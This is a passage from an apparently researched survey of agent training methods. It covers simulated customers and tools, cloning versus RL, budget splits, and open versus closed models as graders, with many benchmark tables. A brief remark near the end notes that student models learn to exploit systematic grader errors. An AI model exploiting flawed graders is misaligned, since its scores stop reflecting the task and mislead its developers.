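Zhao and colleagues, at the Chinese company Meituan, describe their system as the first to put a simulated user inside the RL loop for tool-using agents. They trained three sizes of Qwen3 on retail and airline tasks from τ-bench, after a cold start on about 2,000 trajectories. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o simulated the customer.

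The reward was 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. Zhao and colleagues dropped τ-bench's rule that the agent must also mention certain facts, because they found that the rule kept students from learning to use the tools correctly. A student could therefore earn full reward for Mei Davis's order without telling her either amount.

They tested the students on τ²-bench with GPT-4.1 as the customer. Scores are in percent.

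| Student | Part of the test | Untrained | After cold start | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | Shop | 41.0 | 31.4 | 49.8 |
| | Airline | 12.5 | 16.0 | 19.0 |
| | Telecom | 19.1 | 9.0 | 21.8 |
| 14 billion | Shop | 43.1 | 53.7 | 66.0 |
| | Airline | 14.8 | 24.0 | 38.0 |
| | Telecom | 29.9 | 23.5 | 33.4 |
| 32 billion | Shop | 50.2 | 58.2 | 67.3 |
| | Airline | 23.5 | 31.1 | 45.4 |
| | Telecom | 24.8 | 19.3 | 28.3 |

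The shop and airline gains probably overstate the benefit. The students trained on 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks, the same numbers as in τ-bench's test set, and τ²-bench keeps both businesses with somewhat different tools and policies. Telecom is a fairer test because it was new to the students. The cold start lowered their telecom scores, but RL then raised them to 2.7 to 3.5 points above where they began. The largest student also improved on the agent tasks of ACEBench, another tool-use benchmark, from 72.5% to 76.6% after the cold start and 82.5% after RL.

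When Zhao and colleagues skipped the cold start and trained the largest student only through practice with GPT-4o, it scored 61.6% on shop tasks, 41.0% on airline and 28.1% on telecom. All three scores were higher than with the cold start alone. On the multi-turn part of BFCLv3, though, practice alone added nothing, while the cold start alone added 6.4 points.

The experiment used only GPT-4o as the simulated customer in training, so it doesn't show whether a weaker model would have worked as well. Qian and colleagues trained mostly with the open model Qwen3-32B as the user because stronger models cost too much, then repeated the training of two students with GPT-4o. The students trained with GPT-4o generally did better, though the training curves differed only slightly. GPT-4o also played the user in the test, so those students may have done better simply because they had trained with the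 same model.

### Training the customer first

Gao and colleagues also used an open model as the customer, to avoid the cost and unreliable connections of commercial models. Their student, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, already scored 85.4% on telecom after supervised training. With an unmodified copy of Qwen3 as the customer, RL lowered the student's score to 75.6%. They then fine-tuned the customer on synthetic conversations until it followed its instructions reliably. With this customer, RL raised the student's score to 95.6%, so the customer's quality alone made a 20-point difference.

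They also used the tuned customer to train a larger student. The table gives the percentage of τ²-bench tasks each student completed, again with GPT-4.1 as the customer in the test.

| Student | Part of the test | Untrained | After supervised training | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | Airline | 56.0 | 60.0 | 70.5 |
| | Shop | 54.2 | 69.1 | 75.0 |
| | Telecom | 28.5 | 85.4 | 95.6 |
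| 235 billion | Airline | 58.0 | 64.0 | 73.0 |
| | Shop | 59.9 | 71.5 | 75.0 |
| | Telecom | 53.7 | 87.9 | 98.3 |

RL added between 3.5 and 10.5 points. Supervised training produced most of the gain on telecom tasks, while RL contributed more on airline tasks. The larger student matched Gemini 3.0 Pro, a leading model of late 2025, on airline tasks and beat it by 0.3 points on telecom tasks, but trailed it by about 10 points on shop tasks. RL also made the student more consistent, raising the share of telecom tasks it completed in all four attempts from 70.2% to 84.2%.

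These telecom scores are far higher than those of Zhao and colleagues' students, mainly because Gao and colleagues generated telecom tasks for training. They also trained a separate student for each part of the test. A single 235-billion-parameter student trained on all three parts scored 71.0% on airline, 79.0% on shop and 93.0% on telecom.

Doubling the rollouts per update from 256 to 512 raised the smaller student's airline score from 64.0% to 70.5%, which fits the idea that larger batches average out the simulated customer's variability. It also doubles the number of conversations to simulate. Discarding groups in which every rollout had the same reward helped by a similar amount. But this filter can't remove the customer's mistakes, because a group with three successes and one attempt spoiled by the customer has mixed rewards and is kept.

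### What happens with real people

All of these scores come from tests in which a language model plays the customer, as it does in training. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested their assistants with 283 people. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant with the same RL method and graders, and changed only the simulated user.

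The simplest simulator was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model prompted to role-play a person with a given goal. The second version opened each conversation with a real person's first message, and the third added a persona, such as an impatient user. For the fourth, the researchers fine-tuned the same Qwen model on the user messages in WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

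In the study with people, each participant worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement for at least five turns. At every turn, they saw replies from two assistants and chose the better one. The researchers also compared the assistants on WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, using three small closed models as judges. The table shows how often each trained assistant beat the untrained one.

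| Simulated user in training | WildBench (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play from a prompt | 55.4 | 50.6 |
| Role-play, with a real first message | 59.9 | not tested |
| Role-play, with a persona as well | 61.3 | not tested |
| Fine-tuned on people's messages | 68.4 | 58.1 |

People did not measurably prefer the assistant trained with simple role-play to the untrained one, since the 95% confidence interval for its win rate (46.5% to 54.9%) includes 50%. They did prefer the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the untrained one (54.3% to 61.8%), and it also won 57.3% of its direct comparisons with the role-play-trained assistant.

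Testing an assistant only with the simulator it was trained on can hide weaknesses. Graders gave the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator 88.5 out of 100 when that simulator played the user, up from 68.5 before training, but only 72.9 when the fine-tuned simulator played the user. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 88.7 with the role-playing simulator and 82.5 with the fine-tuned one. Suh and colleagues think role-playing models are too predictable and cooperative, so an assistant trained with one adapts to a narrow range of behaviour.

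A larger role-playing model didn't clearly help. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the user, the trained assistant won 63.3% of WildBench comparisons against the untrained one, compared with 61.3% with the smaller model, a difference within the margin of error. Enlarging the fine-tuned simulator from 7 to 32 billion parameters raised the win rate from 67.9% to 75.0%. Suh and colleagues didn't try a closed frontier model as the user, and one might do better than a 32-billion-parameter model. But a closed model working from a brief is also role-playing, and these results give little reason to think that more capability would make it write like a real customer. Training on a record of how people actually write did help, and a developer can't get that record by sending more requests to a stronger model.

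The finding may not apply to customer service. The assistants had no tools, and the fine-tuned simulator's advantage over simple role-play was largest for creative writing and not statistically significant for maths and coding, where answers are usually right or wrong. Mei Davis's order also has one correct outcome, so a role-playing customer may be good enough for much of that training. But the student still has to understand the customer, and real customers may be harder to understand than simulated ones.

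Real people are sometimes easier for a student model to work with than simulated users. Qian and colleagues had people play a guessing game with their trained students, in which the student guesses what the other player is thinking of. The 4-billion-parameter student succeeded 78% of the time with people and 61% with GPT-4o. GPT-4o mostly answered yes, no or maybe, while people gave hints. Qian and colleagues report no results for an untrained student playing with people, so the experiment doesn't show how much the training helped.

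### A model in place of the software

A language model can also stand in for the database and the tools. Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) call their version Simia-RL in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*. When the student calls a tool, OpenAI's o4-mini writes the reply, based on the tool descriptions, the conversation so far and one sample trajectory. If the student looks up a customer who doesn't exist in any database, the simulator makes up a plausible address, birth date and payment card, and tries to keep them consistent with the earlier conversation. At the end, o4-mini also decides whether the student succeeded.

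Li and colleagues first trained their student models to copy trajectories that GPT-5 and o4-mini had written. This raised an 8-billion-parameter student's average score on the airline and retail parts of τ²-bench from 23.8% to 49.3%. RL with simulated tools then raised it only to 51.0%. A 7-billion-parameter student rose from 14.7% to 40.1% after copying and to 42.8% after RL.

On OfficeBench, which tests office work across several applications, they also ran RL with the real software for comparison:

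| Training of the 7-billion-parameter student | Two applications (%) | Three applications (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Copying only | 57.8 | 27.3 |
| Copying, then RL with real software | 60.8 | 28.6 |
| Copying, then RL with simulated software | 64.7 | 34.5 |

The simulated software did better, but the percentages imply only about 50 tasks in each column, so it beat the real software by about two tasks in one column and three in the other. Li and colleagues suggest that the simulator's error messages were more helpful. The real software gave a short, fixed failure message, while o4-mini's messages gave the reason, for example that a meeting overlapped with a lunch break. Such hints let the student reach a reward it would otherwise have missed, which helps when most attempts fail. But the student could also learn to rely on explanations that real software doesn't give.

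Agent World Model, by Wang and colleagues, makes a similar comparison at a larger scale. One set of students trained in the executable environments that GPT-5 had written, and another trained on the same tasks with GPT-5 simulating the tools. Scores are in percent.

| Student | Test | Untrained | Simulated tools | Executable tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | BFCLv3 | 54.9 | 55.5 | 64.5 |
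| | τ²-bench | 15.8 | 13.7 | 22.6 |
| | MCP-Universe | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.7 |
| 8 billion | BFCLv3 | 53.8 | 52.5 | 65.9 |
| | τ²-bench | 26.4 | 31.3 | 33.5 |
| | MCP-Universe | 6.7 | 6.1 | 11.2 |
| 14 billion | BFCLv3 | 61.3 | 67.7 | 70.2 |
| | τ²-bench | 36.7 | 31.4 | 39.0 |
| | MCP-Universe | 8.4 | 10.6 | 12.3 |

Executable tools gave better results than simulated tools in all nine comparisons, and in four of them training with simulated tools made the student worse than it was before training. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to consistency. A database that records a refund will still show it ten steps later, while a model simulating the database has to reconstruct the refund from the conversation and may contradict its earlier output.

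Losing the ability to check results with code may matter just as much. Simulated tools leave no database for code to inspect, so the grader presumably had only the transcript. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, students trained in executable environments with a transcript-only grader did about as well as students trained with simulated tools. Each group was ahead in four of the nine comparisons, and they tied in one. The simulated replies may therefore have been good enough to learn from, and the weaker reward may explain much of the gap.

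For part of their cold-start data, Zhao and colleagues gave the model simulating the tools a small synthetic database, and had human experts and DeepSeek-R1 filter out faulty trajectories. The database gives the simulator fixed facts to work from, but this kind of filtering would be hard to keep up during RL, when the student produces thousands of new rollouts.

### A model call at every step

Each message from a simulated user takes a separate model call, which normally includes the whole conversation so far. Suppose the brief is 1,000 tokens long, the simulated user sends ten messages, and each exchange adds 200 tokens. The simulator then reads 1,000 tokens before its first message and 2,800 before its last, for a total of 19,000 across the ten calls. If its messages average 50 tokens, the conversation costs about 11 cents at the prices Thompson gives for OpenAI's Sol, before any discount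 for repeated text. At that rate, a run the size of Zhao and colleagues' would cost about $3,600, and a run with 20 million rollouts would cost about $2.2 million.

Simulated tools usually cost more, because the prompt also has to describe every tool. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took an average of 8.5 steps per task in Agent World Model. At that rate, the 98,304 rollouts of a full training run would need about 840,000 simulated replies. If the simulator reads 10,000 tokens and writes 300 for each reply, the run would cost about $49,000 at Sol's prices. Even at a fifth of those prices, it would cost close to $10,000, far more than the few hundred dollars it cost to have GPT-5 write the executable versions.

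The delay is harder to avoid than the expense. Wang and colleagues grade finished rollouts in the background while the student starts on the next ones, so grading hardly slows training. But the student can't continue a rollout until each simulated reply arrives. If each reply takes four seconds, twenty of them add 80 seconds to a rollout. Developers can run many rollouts in parallel to keep their processors busy, but then the simulator must handle hundreds of requests at once.

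For tools, a developer can avoid both problems by having a model write the software once. Conversation is harder to code, so training a customer-service agent will probably still require a model call for each message from the simulated customer. Gao and colleagues ran the customer model themselves, which avoids API fees but uses computing power that could otherwise go to the agent being trained.

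## Whether this passes on more capability than copying trajectories

To show whether trajectories, tasks or grades from a closed model produce the best agent, an experiment would have to hold fixed the student model, the tasks, the money spent on the frontier model and the compute used to train the student.

*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) looks at earlier studies in which a stronger model steps in partway through the student's attempts, and finds that many ignore the stronger model's cost or match only the number of trajectories kept. Matching only that number leaves out the length of each trajectory and the cost of the discarded ones. For *Fisher-R1* (2026), an agent for statistical testing, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 4,611 trajectories, and the developers kept 3,851 and discarded the rest, about one in six.

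Spending the same amount on recordings as on verdicts also leads to very different amounts of computing. Suppose a trajectory is 15,000 tokens long and the agent writes a quarter of them, in 20 messages. The model rereads the conversation before each message, so at the prices Thompson gives for OpenAI's Sol, one recording costs about 86 cents before any discount for repeated text. A 500-token verdict on a finished rollout of the same length costs 9 cents. The price of 100,000 recordings would therefore buy about 960,000 verdicts, enough for nearly ten runs the size of Agent World Model's, but the student would first have to produce a rollout for each verdict.

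Four experiments come close enough to a fair comparison to be useful. Each kept the student the same but did not meet at least one of the other conditions. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) compared copying a closed model's answers with learning from its preferences. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Ammanabrolu, 2025) divided a fixed budget between demonstrations and practice in a text game. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (Wang, Verma and colleagues, 2026) did much the same for maths, summaries and chat. *Data Recipes for Agentic Models* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes the OpenThoughts-Agent project, which trains agents that work at a command line.

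| Experiment | Tasks | Spending on the stronger model | Student's computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Same prompts | One answer or one preference per prompt | Not matched |
| Wang and Ammanabrolu | Same game | Assumed prices, no frontier model | Not measured |
| Wang, Verma and colleagues | Similar prompts | Same number of examples | Left out as small |
| Raoof and colleagues | Different | Ten times as many trajectories on one side | About twice as many GPU-hours on one side |

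Only Sharma and colleagues used closed models on both sides of the comparison, and their students weren't agents.

### Copying GPT-4 or learning from its preferences

In early 2024, developers of open chat models often trained a student model to copy GPT-3.5's answers, then trained it on GPT-4's preferences between pairs of answers. The second stage helped a lot, but Sharma and colleagues suspected that much of the improvement came from switching to a better teacher, GPT-4, rather than from the use of feedback.

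They took prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and trained several open base models in two ways. In the feedback version, the student copied answers to 10% of the prompts. For the rest, GPT-4 or Claude chose the better of two answers, and training made the student favour it. In the cloning version, the student copied the closed model's answers to every prompt.

Feedback raised win rates by more than ten points for most students first trained on GPT-3.5's answers. But students trained only to copy GPT-4 or Claude did as well or better, whichever base model they started from. When GPT-4 also wrote the answers for the first stage, its preferences added little or nothing. This was so even though the model that gave the preferences also judged the test, which should have favoured the students trained on them.

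Sharma and colleagues explain this with a simulation in which a student chooses among 100 actions. The teacher's choices are mostly around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Feedback improves the student, but imitation improves it more, because the student rarely tries an action worth reinforcing. They expected that feedback could improve the student more than imitation if the student's attempts included actions better than the teacher's.

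Their students had little chance to get that far, because they learned from a fixed set of answer pairs and couldn't make new attempts as they improved. One answer in each pair also came from the teacher, so the feedback version involved some copying too.

Later results depend on the amount of data and the kind of task. Wang, Verma and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Raghavendra and colleagues that supervised training works best when data is scarce, while preference training becomes more worthwhile as the budget grows. Sharma and colleagues proposed that feedback helps when the model giving it is better than the one that wrote the demonstrations. Results from DR Tulu, a research agent that Shao and colleagues trained, challenge this more directly. Its graders were weaker than GPT-5, which wrote its demonstrations, but practice still raised its scores substantially. Unlike the 2024 students,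 DR Tulu could search, see the results and try again. The experiment doesn't show how much more GPT-5 trajectories would have helped instead.

### Ninety-five sources of tasks and five teachers

Raoof and colleagues ran more than 100 experiments on OpenThoughts-Agent. In most of them, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 student to copy 10,000 trajectories, usually recorded from GLM-4.7, an open model. They then tested the student on 100 of the bugs from SWE-bench Verified and on two sets of command-line tasks, one of them Terminal-Bench 2.0.

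The first experiment compared 95 sources of tasks and kept everything else the same. On the bug-fixing test, the students' scores ranged from 0% to 32.3%, and SWE-smith's artificially broken repositories produced the highest score. Scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 ranged from 0.4% to 10.9%, and the best source was a forum where people ask questions about their computers. Students trained on SWE-smith averaged 18.8% across all three tests, compared with 9.5% for the median source.

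They then kept the tasks fixed and changed the teacher:

| Teacher | Bug fixing (%) | Average of three tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 33.33 | 18.6 |
| GLM 5 | 33.00 | 18.3 |
| GLM 4.7 | 28.00 | 18.2 |
| GLM 4.6 | 26.00 | 16.5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 21.67 | 11.9 |

GPT-5.3-Codex, the only closed model of the five, was the strongest agent and the worst teacher. Raoof and colleagues don't test why. Developers of closed models hide their models' reasoning, so its trajectories may have lacked the part most useful to copy.

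On bug fixing, scores varied by 32 points between task sources and by 12 between teachers. This comparison overstates the importance of tasks, because there were 95 sources and only five teachers, and some of the sources had little to do with software bugs. Using the best source instead of the middle one added about 9 points to the three-test average, and using the best teacher instead of the worst added almost 7. So even a developer who only copies trajectories has good reason to spend money on tasks.

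A closed model was more useful for choosing tasks than for demonstrating how to do them. The researchers had GPT-5 respond to candidate tasks and kept those with the longest responses, treating length as a sign of difficulty. Student models trained on these tasks averaged 17.4%, compared with 14.1% for those trained on randomly selected tasks. But keeping the tasks with the shortest responses gave 16.0%, also better than random, so difficulty can't fully explain the gain.

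Having a model rewrite tasks to make them harder or add constraints made no reliable difference with 10,000 trajectories. Rewriting mattered once the project began to run out of tasks. When the researchers recorded more attempts at the same tasks, a larger 32-billion-parameter student stopped improving at about 32,000 trajectories. They then expanded one source from 997 questions to more than 21,000 reworded versions. With the expanded set, increasing the number of trajectories from 32,000 to 100,000 added 7.7 points on bug fixing and 5.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

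### Ten times the trajectories, or practice

OpenThoughts-Agent also compared additional cloning against RL, again using the 8-billion-parameter student. This table gives averages over seven tests, including ones on function calling, medical records and financial research.

| Training | Average (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 10.2 |
| 10,000 trajectories | 24.3 |
| 100,000 trajectories | 27.4 |
| 10,000 trajectories, then RL on 5,000 tasks | 27.9 |

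The last two results are effectively tied, because repeated RL runs differed by about 2 points. But the student trained on 100,000 trajectories did better on the full SWE-bench Verified (38.9% against 31.9%) and on medical records, while the one trained with RL did better on function calling (71.5% against 65.9%) and financial research.

According to the project's timings, copying 100,000 trajectories took about 2,900 GPU-hours, while the shorter copying stage and RL together took about 1,500, mostly on older, slower chips. The combined approach also needed only a tenth as many trajectories from the teacher. RL needed no language model as a grader, because the tasks were small Python functions with automatically generated tests.

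This favourable result depended on finding the right tasks. Raoof and colleagues ran RL with eight task sources, each time starting from the same student, which averaged 15.1% on the three main tests. The best source raised that average to 21.7% and the next best to 17.4%. With four of the others, it stayed within half a point of 15.1%. The 27.9% comes from the best source, although the team had also chosen its cloning recipe from many candidates.

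Those Python functions were the best source for RL but ranked 85th of 95 for cloning. SWE-smith ranked first for cloning but sixth of eight for RL. The student had already copied trajectories on SWE-smith tasks before RL began, so it may have had less left to learn from them. Still, using the same tasks for both methods may not make a comparison fair, because the choice of tasks could decide which method wins.

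Without any copying, RL raised the student's average on the three main tests only from 2.7% to 3.6%, compared with 21.7% for the student that copied first. The student that hadn't copied could barely operate the command-line software, so it had almost no successes to learn from. *BAGEN* (2026) describes a similar failure on a narrower task, estimating how much of its budget an agent still needs. With RL alone, the model ended up calling every task impossible.

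Larger students may have the same problem. Two other teams trained 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 models with RL alone. In Raoof and colleagues' tests, these models averaged 26.9% and 26.7%, compared with 22.8% for the untrained model and 44.8% for the same model after it was trained to copy 100,000 trajectories. The comparison is rough because both RL models were trained on only about 4,500 tasks.

Raoof and colleagues don't report a run that adds RL to training on the 100,000 trajectories, so their results don't show whether the two gains add up. The demonstrations in these comparisons also came from an open model, so the results compare copying with practice but don't show how much either would gain from a closed model.

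### Dividing a fixed budget

Wang and Ammanabrolu gave a 1.5-billion-parameter student model a budget of 1,000 units for learning a text game, in which the player types commands to move between rooms and handle objects. Each demonstration, a correct solution supplied by the game itself, counted as 10 units, and each practice episode counted as 1. They trained the student on small quests and also tested it on longer ones in a larger world.

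| Demonstrations | Practice episodes | Familiar quests (%) | Longer quests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 54 | 11 |
| 20 | 800 | 62 | 15 |
| 40 | 600 | 72 | 44 |
| 60 | 400 | 85 | 59 |
| 80 | 200 | 95 | 35 |
| 100 | 0 | 95 | 55 |

Wang and Ammanabrolu recommend 60 demonstrations and 400 episodes, and conclude that RL is essential for generalising to harder tasks. The table only weakly supports this conclusion. Demonstrations alone did 10 points better than this mix on familiar quests and only 4 points worse on longer ones, where scores vary so much that 4 points could easily be chance. It is much clearer that RL alone does poorly, since even 5,000 episodes, five times the budget, produced only 12% on the longer quests.

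The exact split of examples between supervised training and a later stage may not matter much. Wang, Verma and colleagues trained students of up to 14 billion parameters on as many as 15,000 examples, using 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of them for supervised training and the rest for the later stage, usually preference training. For most tasks, splits covering 55% to 75% of the possible range brought a student within 10% of the best score. This range was generally wider for larger students.

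However, a 10% margin is generous. On a score of 28% it amounts to 2.8 points, more than the difference between OpenThoughts-Agent's two routes. The researchers also ignore compute costs, which they put at no more than $0.0003 per example. Ignoring them is reasonable for short answers, but an agent's rollouts can cost far more than its examples.

The better method may also vary by task. *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compares the length a model is allowed to write with the length it needs to find a solution. In theory, a model learns most efficiently from RL when the two are about equal. Successful solutions also vary most at that point, which makes them hardest to learn from by supervised training.

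### How much information the frontier model supplies

Another way to compare the routes is to count the bits that pass from the frontier model to the student. In Agent World Model, GPT-5 gave each rollout one of four labels, and Wang and colleagues turned these into three rewards: 1, 0.1 and 0. A choice among three values carries at most

log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits

and only if all three are equally likely. The 98,304 verdicts of a full run therefore carry at most about 156,000 bits, or 19 kilobytes. If 70% of rollouts failed, 10% were partly complete and 20% succeeded, each verdict would carry 1.16 bits and the total would be 14 kilobytes. The student uses even less than that, because GRPO learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all the same.

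Trajectories and environments contain far more. The longer trajectories that OpenThoughts-Agent selected average about 15,000 tokens. In the project's test transcripts, the agent wrote roughly a quarter of the text, and the rest was software output and instructions. The table assumes the same share for the selected trajectories, along with four bytes per token and 40 characters per line of code. Because text is partly predictable, the last column estimates its compressed size, assuming half a bit per token.

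| What the frontier model supplies | Amount | Plain text | Compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts | 98,304 | – | 19 KB at most |
| Environment code | 1,000 environments of 1,985 lines | 80 MB | 1.2 MB |
| Trajectories | 100,000, with 3,750 agent tokens each | 1.5 GB | 23 MB |

On these assumptions, the trajectories contain more than a thousand times as much information as the verdicts, and the environments contain more than sixty times as much as the verdicts. A frontier model that writes environments therefore passes on a substantial amount of its knowledge, although the student is exposed to it only through the tools' behaviour.

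The grader sends at most 19 kilobytes, but the student can learn more than that because it also draws on its pre-training and on the environment's replies during every rollout. The verdicts only have to indicate which of the student's own actions to repeat.

Verdicts are an efficient way to reinforce behaviour that the student already produces occasionally, but a very inefficient way to teach it facts that it can't find. Suppose that Mei Davis's refund required a six-digit code. A recording would contain the code, but a student trained only on verdicts would have to guess it, which would take about half a million attempts on average. If the shop had a tool for looking up the code, the student would only have to learn to use the tool. If it already did so in one attempt out of ten, a few groups of rollouts might be enough to make it do so consistently.

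In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) froze a Qwen2.5 model with 7.6 billion parameters and used RL to train just 13 numbers that adjusted its weights, 26 bytes in all. Its average on six maths tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1%. Training all the parameters raised it to 55.2%, so training the 13 numbers achieved about two-thirds of that gain. The model must already have had most of the necessary ability, and the researchers note that Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pre-training.

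Supervised training did worse with such a small update. On a test of school maths problems, the student with 13 trained parameters scored 91% after RL and 83% after copying the dataset's answers. Morris and colleagues suggest that copying needs a larger update because a recording doesn't show which details matter. A student that copies a good conversation with Mei Davis has to learn the greeting as well as the decision to check her order. This is a disadvantage when only a few parameters can change, but developers usually train millions or billions, which is enough to learn both.

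A developer can also get more information from each rollout. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) uses models to score every action in a finished rollout between 0 and 1 and adds those scores to the usual reward. If each score has ten possible levels, the scores for 20 actions could carry up to 66 bits, compared with 1.58 for a single verdict. The models in that study struggled to complete tasks whose steps depend on one another, but they could judge which actions had helped.

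Wang and Ammanabrolu found that more detailed rewards made a large difference in a small coding experiment. A student that started at 4% reached 4.2% when rewarded only for passing every test, but 22% when its reward was the share of tests passed. With tests written by GPT-4.1, it reached 9.3%. The evaluation used only 25 tasks and scored the student by the share of tests passed, which favours the student trained on that measure.

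### Epoch AI's estimate

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026) estimates, with low confidence, that distillation might let a developer reach similar broad capabilities with several times less compute.

DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5 models on the outputs of its reasoning model R1. On a difficult science test, the resulting models matched others that had used several times as much pre-training computing, and on a maths test they matched models that had used more than a hundred times as much. Such narrow tests probably exaggerate the benefit. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on a wider range of tests with a sixth as many training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe, so Epoch AI treats this sixfold reduction as an upper bound on distillation's effect. Epoch AI also points to OpenAI's "mini" models, which seem to be several times smaller than the originals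 and only slightly worse on many tests.

There are four main caveats:

- Small students lose a lot. R1 scored 79.8% on a maths competition, its 32-billion-parameter student 72.6% and its 1.5-billion-parameter student 28.9%.
- Distilled models may do better on popular benchmarks than in general use.
- Closed developers could keep their strongest models to themselves.
- A developer that wants broad reasoning ability will probably still need its own environments and its own large-scale RL.

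Epoch AI doubts that the saving makes up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing power, which is roughly the gap it sees between many Chinese developers and the leading American ones. Its evidence mostly concerns students that copy a stronger model's outputs, so the estimate applies mainly to cloning. A closed model that writes environments or grades attempts could help with the RL in the last caveat, but Epoch AI doesn't estimate how much.

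### Stages of one recipe

Developers of agents often use both routes, one after the other. *Orchard* (2026) first trains a 4-billion-parameter model to copy a stronger model's trajectories. The model then practises, and GPT-4.1 uses the screenshots from each rollout to judge whether it did what the user wanted. Practice starts with a limit of 15 steps per task and continues with a limit of 30 once the model stops improving.

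Results so far mostly favour copying trajectories first and then using RL. Song and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter student did better at multi-turn function calling with both stages than with either alone, and Gao and colleagues' students also improved when RL followed supervised training.

Copying seems to pass on more capability at first, when the student rarely succeeds and there are few good attempts for a grader to select. Once the student succeeds fairly often, practice can teach it skills that it would learn slowly or not at all from more recordings. How long to spend on copying depends on the student, since demonstrations before RL helped Hou and colleagues' weak student much more than their newer one. This fits Lambert's view that the supervised stage now accounts for a smaller share of the final result.

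It isn't clear which of the two routes a developer with a limited budget for a closed model should spend more on after a successful cold start. OpenThoughts-Agent's results suggest buying tasks, since an open model could provide the demonstrations and most of the RL task sources it tried added little. But the project didn't compare a closed model with other writers of its RL tasks.

As a compromise between the routes, a developer can buy only a few steps of help from a stronger model, starting where the student got stuck. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* points out that when the stronger model instead takes over the student's attempt and finishes it, much of the money goes on later situations that the student would rarely reach on its own. The student still copies the steps it is given, but its own practice determines which ones the developer needs to buy.

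## Whether open-weight models can fill the same roles

A closed developer can cancel an account or stop selling access to a model, but nobody can take back open weights that people have already downloaded. If an open-weight model writes tasks, grades rollouts and simulates users nearly as well as Claude or GPT, open developers lose little when a closed company shuts them out, as Lambert argues. If open models do these jobs much worse, access to closed models matters a great deal. Several groups have directly compared the work of open and closed models, but fewer have trained student models to see whether the differences matter.

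### Three models as environment builders

Wang and colleagues reran the Agent World Model pipeline, replacing GPT-5 with either Claude Sonnet 4.5 or the open model Qwen3.5-122B. The table compares 100 environments from each model, with 1,000 tasks.

| | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Databases that worked (%) | 88.3 | 100 | 79 |
| Environment code that worked (%) | 86.8 | 99 | 77 |
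| Tasks are feasible (1–5) | 3.99 | 3.84 | 3.15 |
| Tools cover the tasks (1–5) | 4.98 | 4.97 | 4.30 |
| Environments with a bug (%) | 83 | 89 | 100 |
| Bugs per environment | 2.70 | 2.11 | 3.82 |

Closing the gap in working code takes few extra attempts. The success rates are for first attempts, and the pipeline retries whatever crashes. GPT-5 needed 1.13 attempts on average, which matches one retry per failure. On the same assumption, Qwen would need about 1.23. The environments were about equally varied whichever model wrote them, so Wang and colleagues attribute the variety to the pipeline's design.

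Qwen's feasibility rating of 3.15 is more worrying. In the earlier comparison between GPT-5's tasks and EnvScaler's, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave EnvScaler's almost the same rating, 3.14, and judged 47% of them impossible. Claude probably inspected Qwen's tasks too, along with GPT-5's and its own, because the ratings and bug counts for GPT-5's tasks are identical in both comparisons. If the feasibility rating means the same thing in both, nearly half of Qwen's tasks may be impossible.

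A developer could filter out impossible tasks by requiring a working solution, as Wu and colleagues do, or could accept the wasted rollouts. EnvScaler's students did well on τ²-bench despite the impossible tasks. But Wang and colleagues trained students only in GPT-5's environments, so nobody knows how much worse a student trained in Qwen's would do.

### Three models as graders

For the grading test, Wang and colleagues took 100 rollouts that the 8-billion-parameter student had produced during training. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3.5-122B each judged every rollout five times, with access to the results of the checking code. The table shows only whether the grader called the task completed.

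| Grader | Two verdicts on the same rollout agree (%) | Rollouts with mixed verdicts (%) | Verdicts against the grader's own majority (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 95.5 | 9.2 | about 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.8 | 18.0 | about 5 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 88.1 | 23.7 | about 7 |

The last column can be calculated from the other two. When the five verdicts on a rollout are mixed, they split either 4–1 or 3–2. Four of the ten possible pairs disagree in a 4–1 split, and six disagree in a 3–2 split. Qwen's figures imply that each split occurred in about 12% of rollouts, so minority verdicts make up about 7% of all verdicts.

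A training run normally uses one verdict per rollout, so the open grader would add somewhat more noise. A developer could reduce this noise by grading each rollout three times and taking the majority verdict, which is more affordable with a model it runs itself. The order of the graders reversed when Wang and colleagues counted all four labels: the reward flipped on 18.6% of rollouts with Qwen and 25.0% with Claude. The Qwen result is odd, since finer labels should leave more room for disagreement.

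Each figure compares a grader only with itself, so these results don't show that the graders agree with one another, although Wang and colleagues take them as a sign that they do. A grader that passed every rollout would score 100% on consistency, so the test can't detect the systematic errors that a student learns to exploit. The test also didn't involve training students with each grader. The closest evidence on how the choice of grader affects training comes from DR Tulu, where students kept more than three-quarters of the gain from RL when an open 8-billion-parameter model replaced both GPT models.

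### One small model in every role

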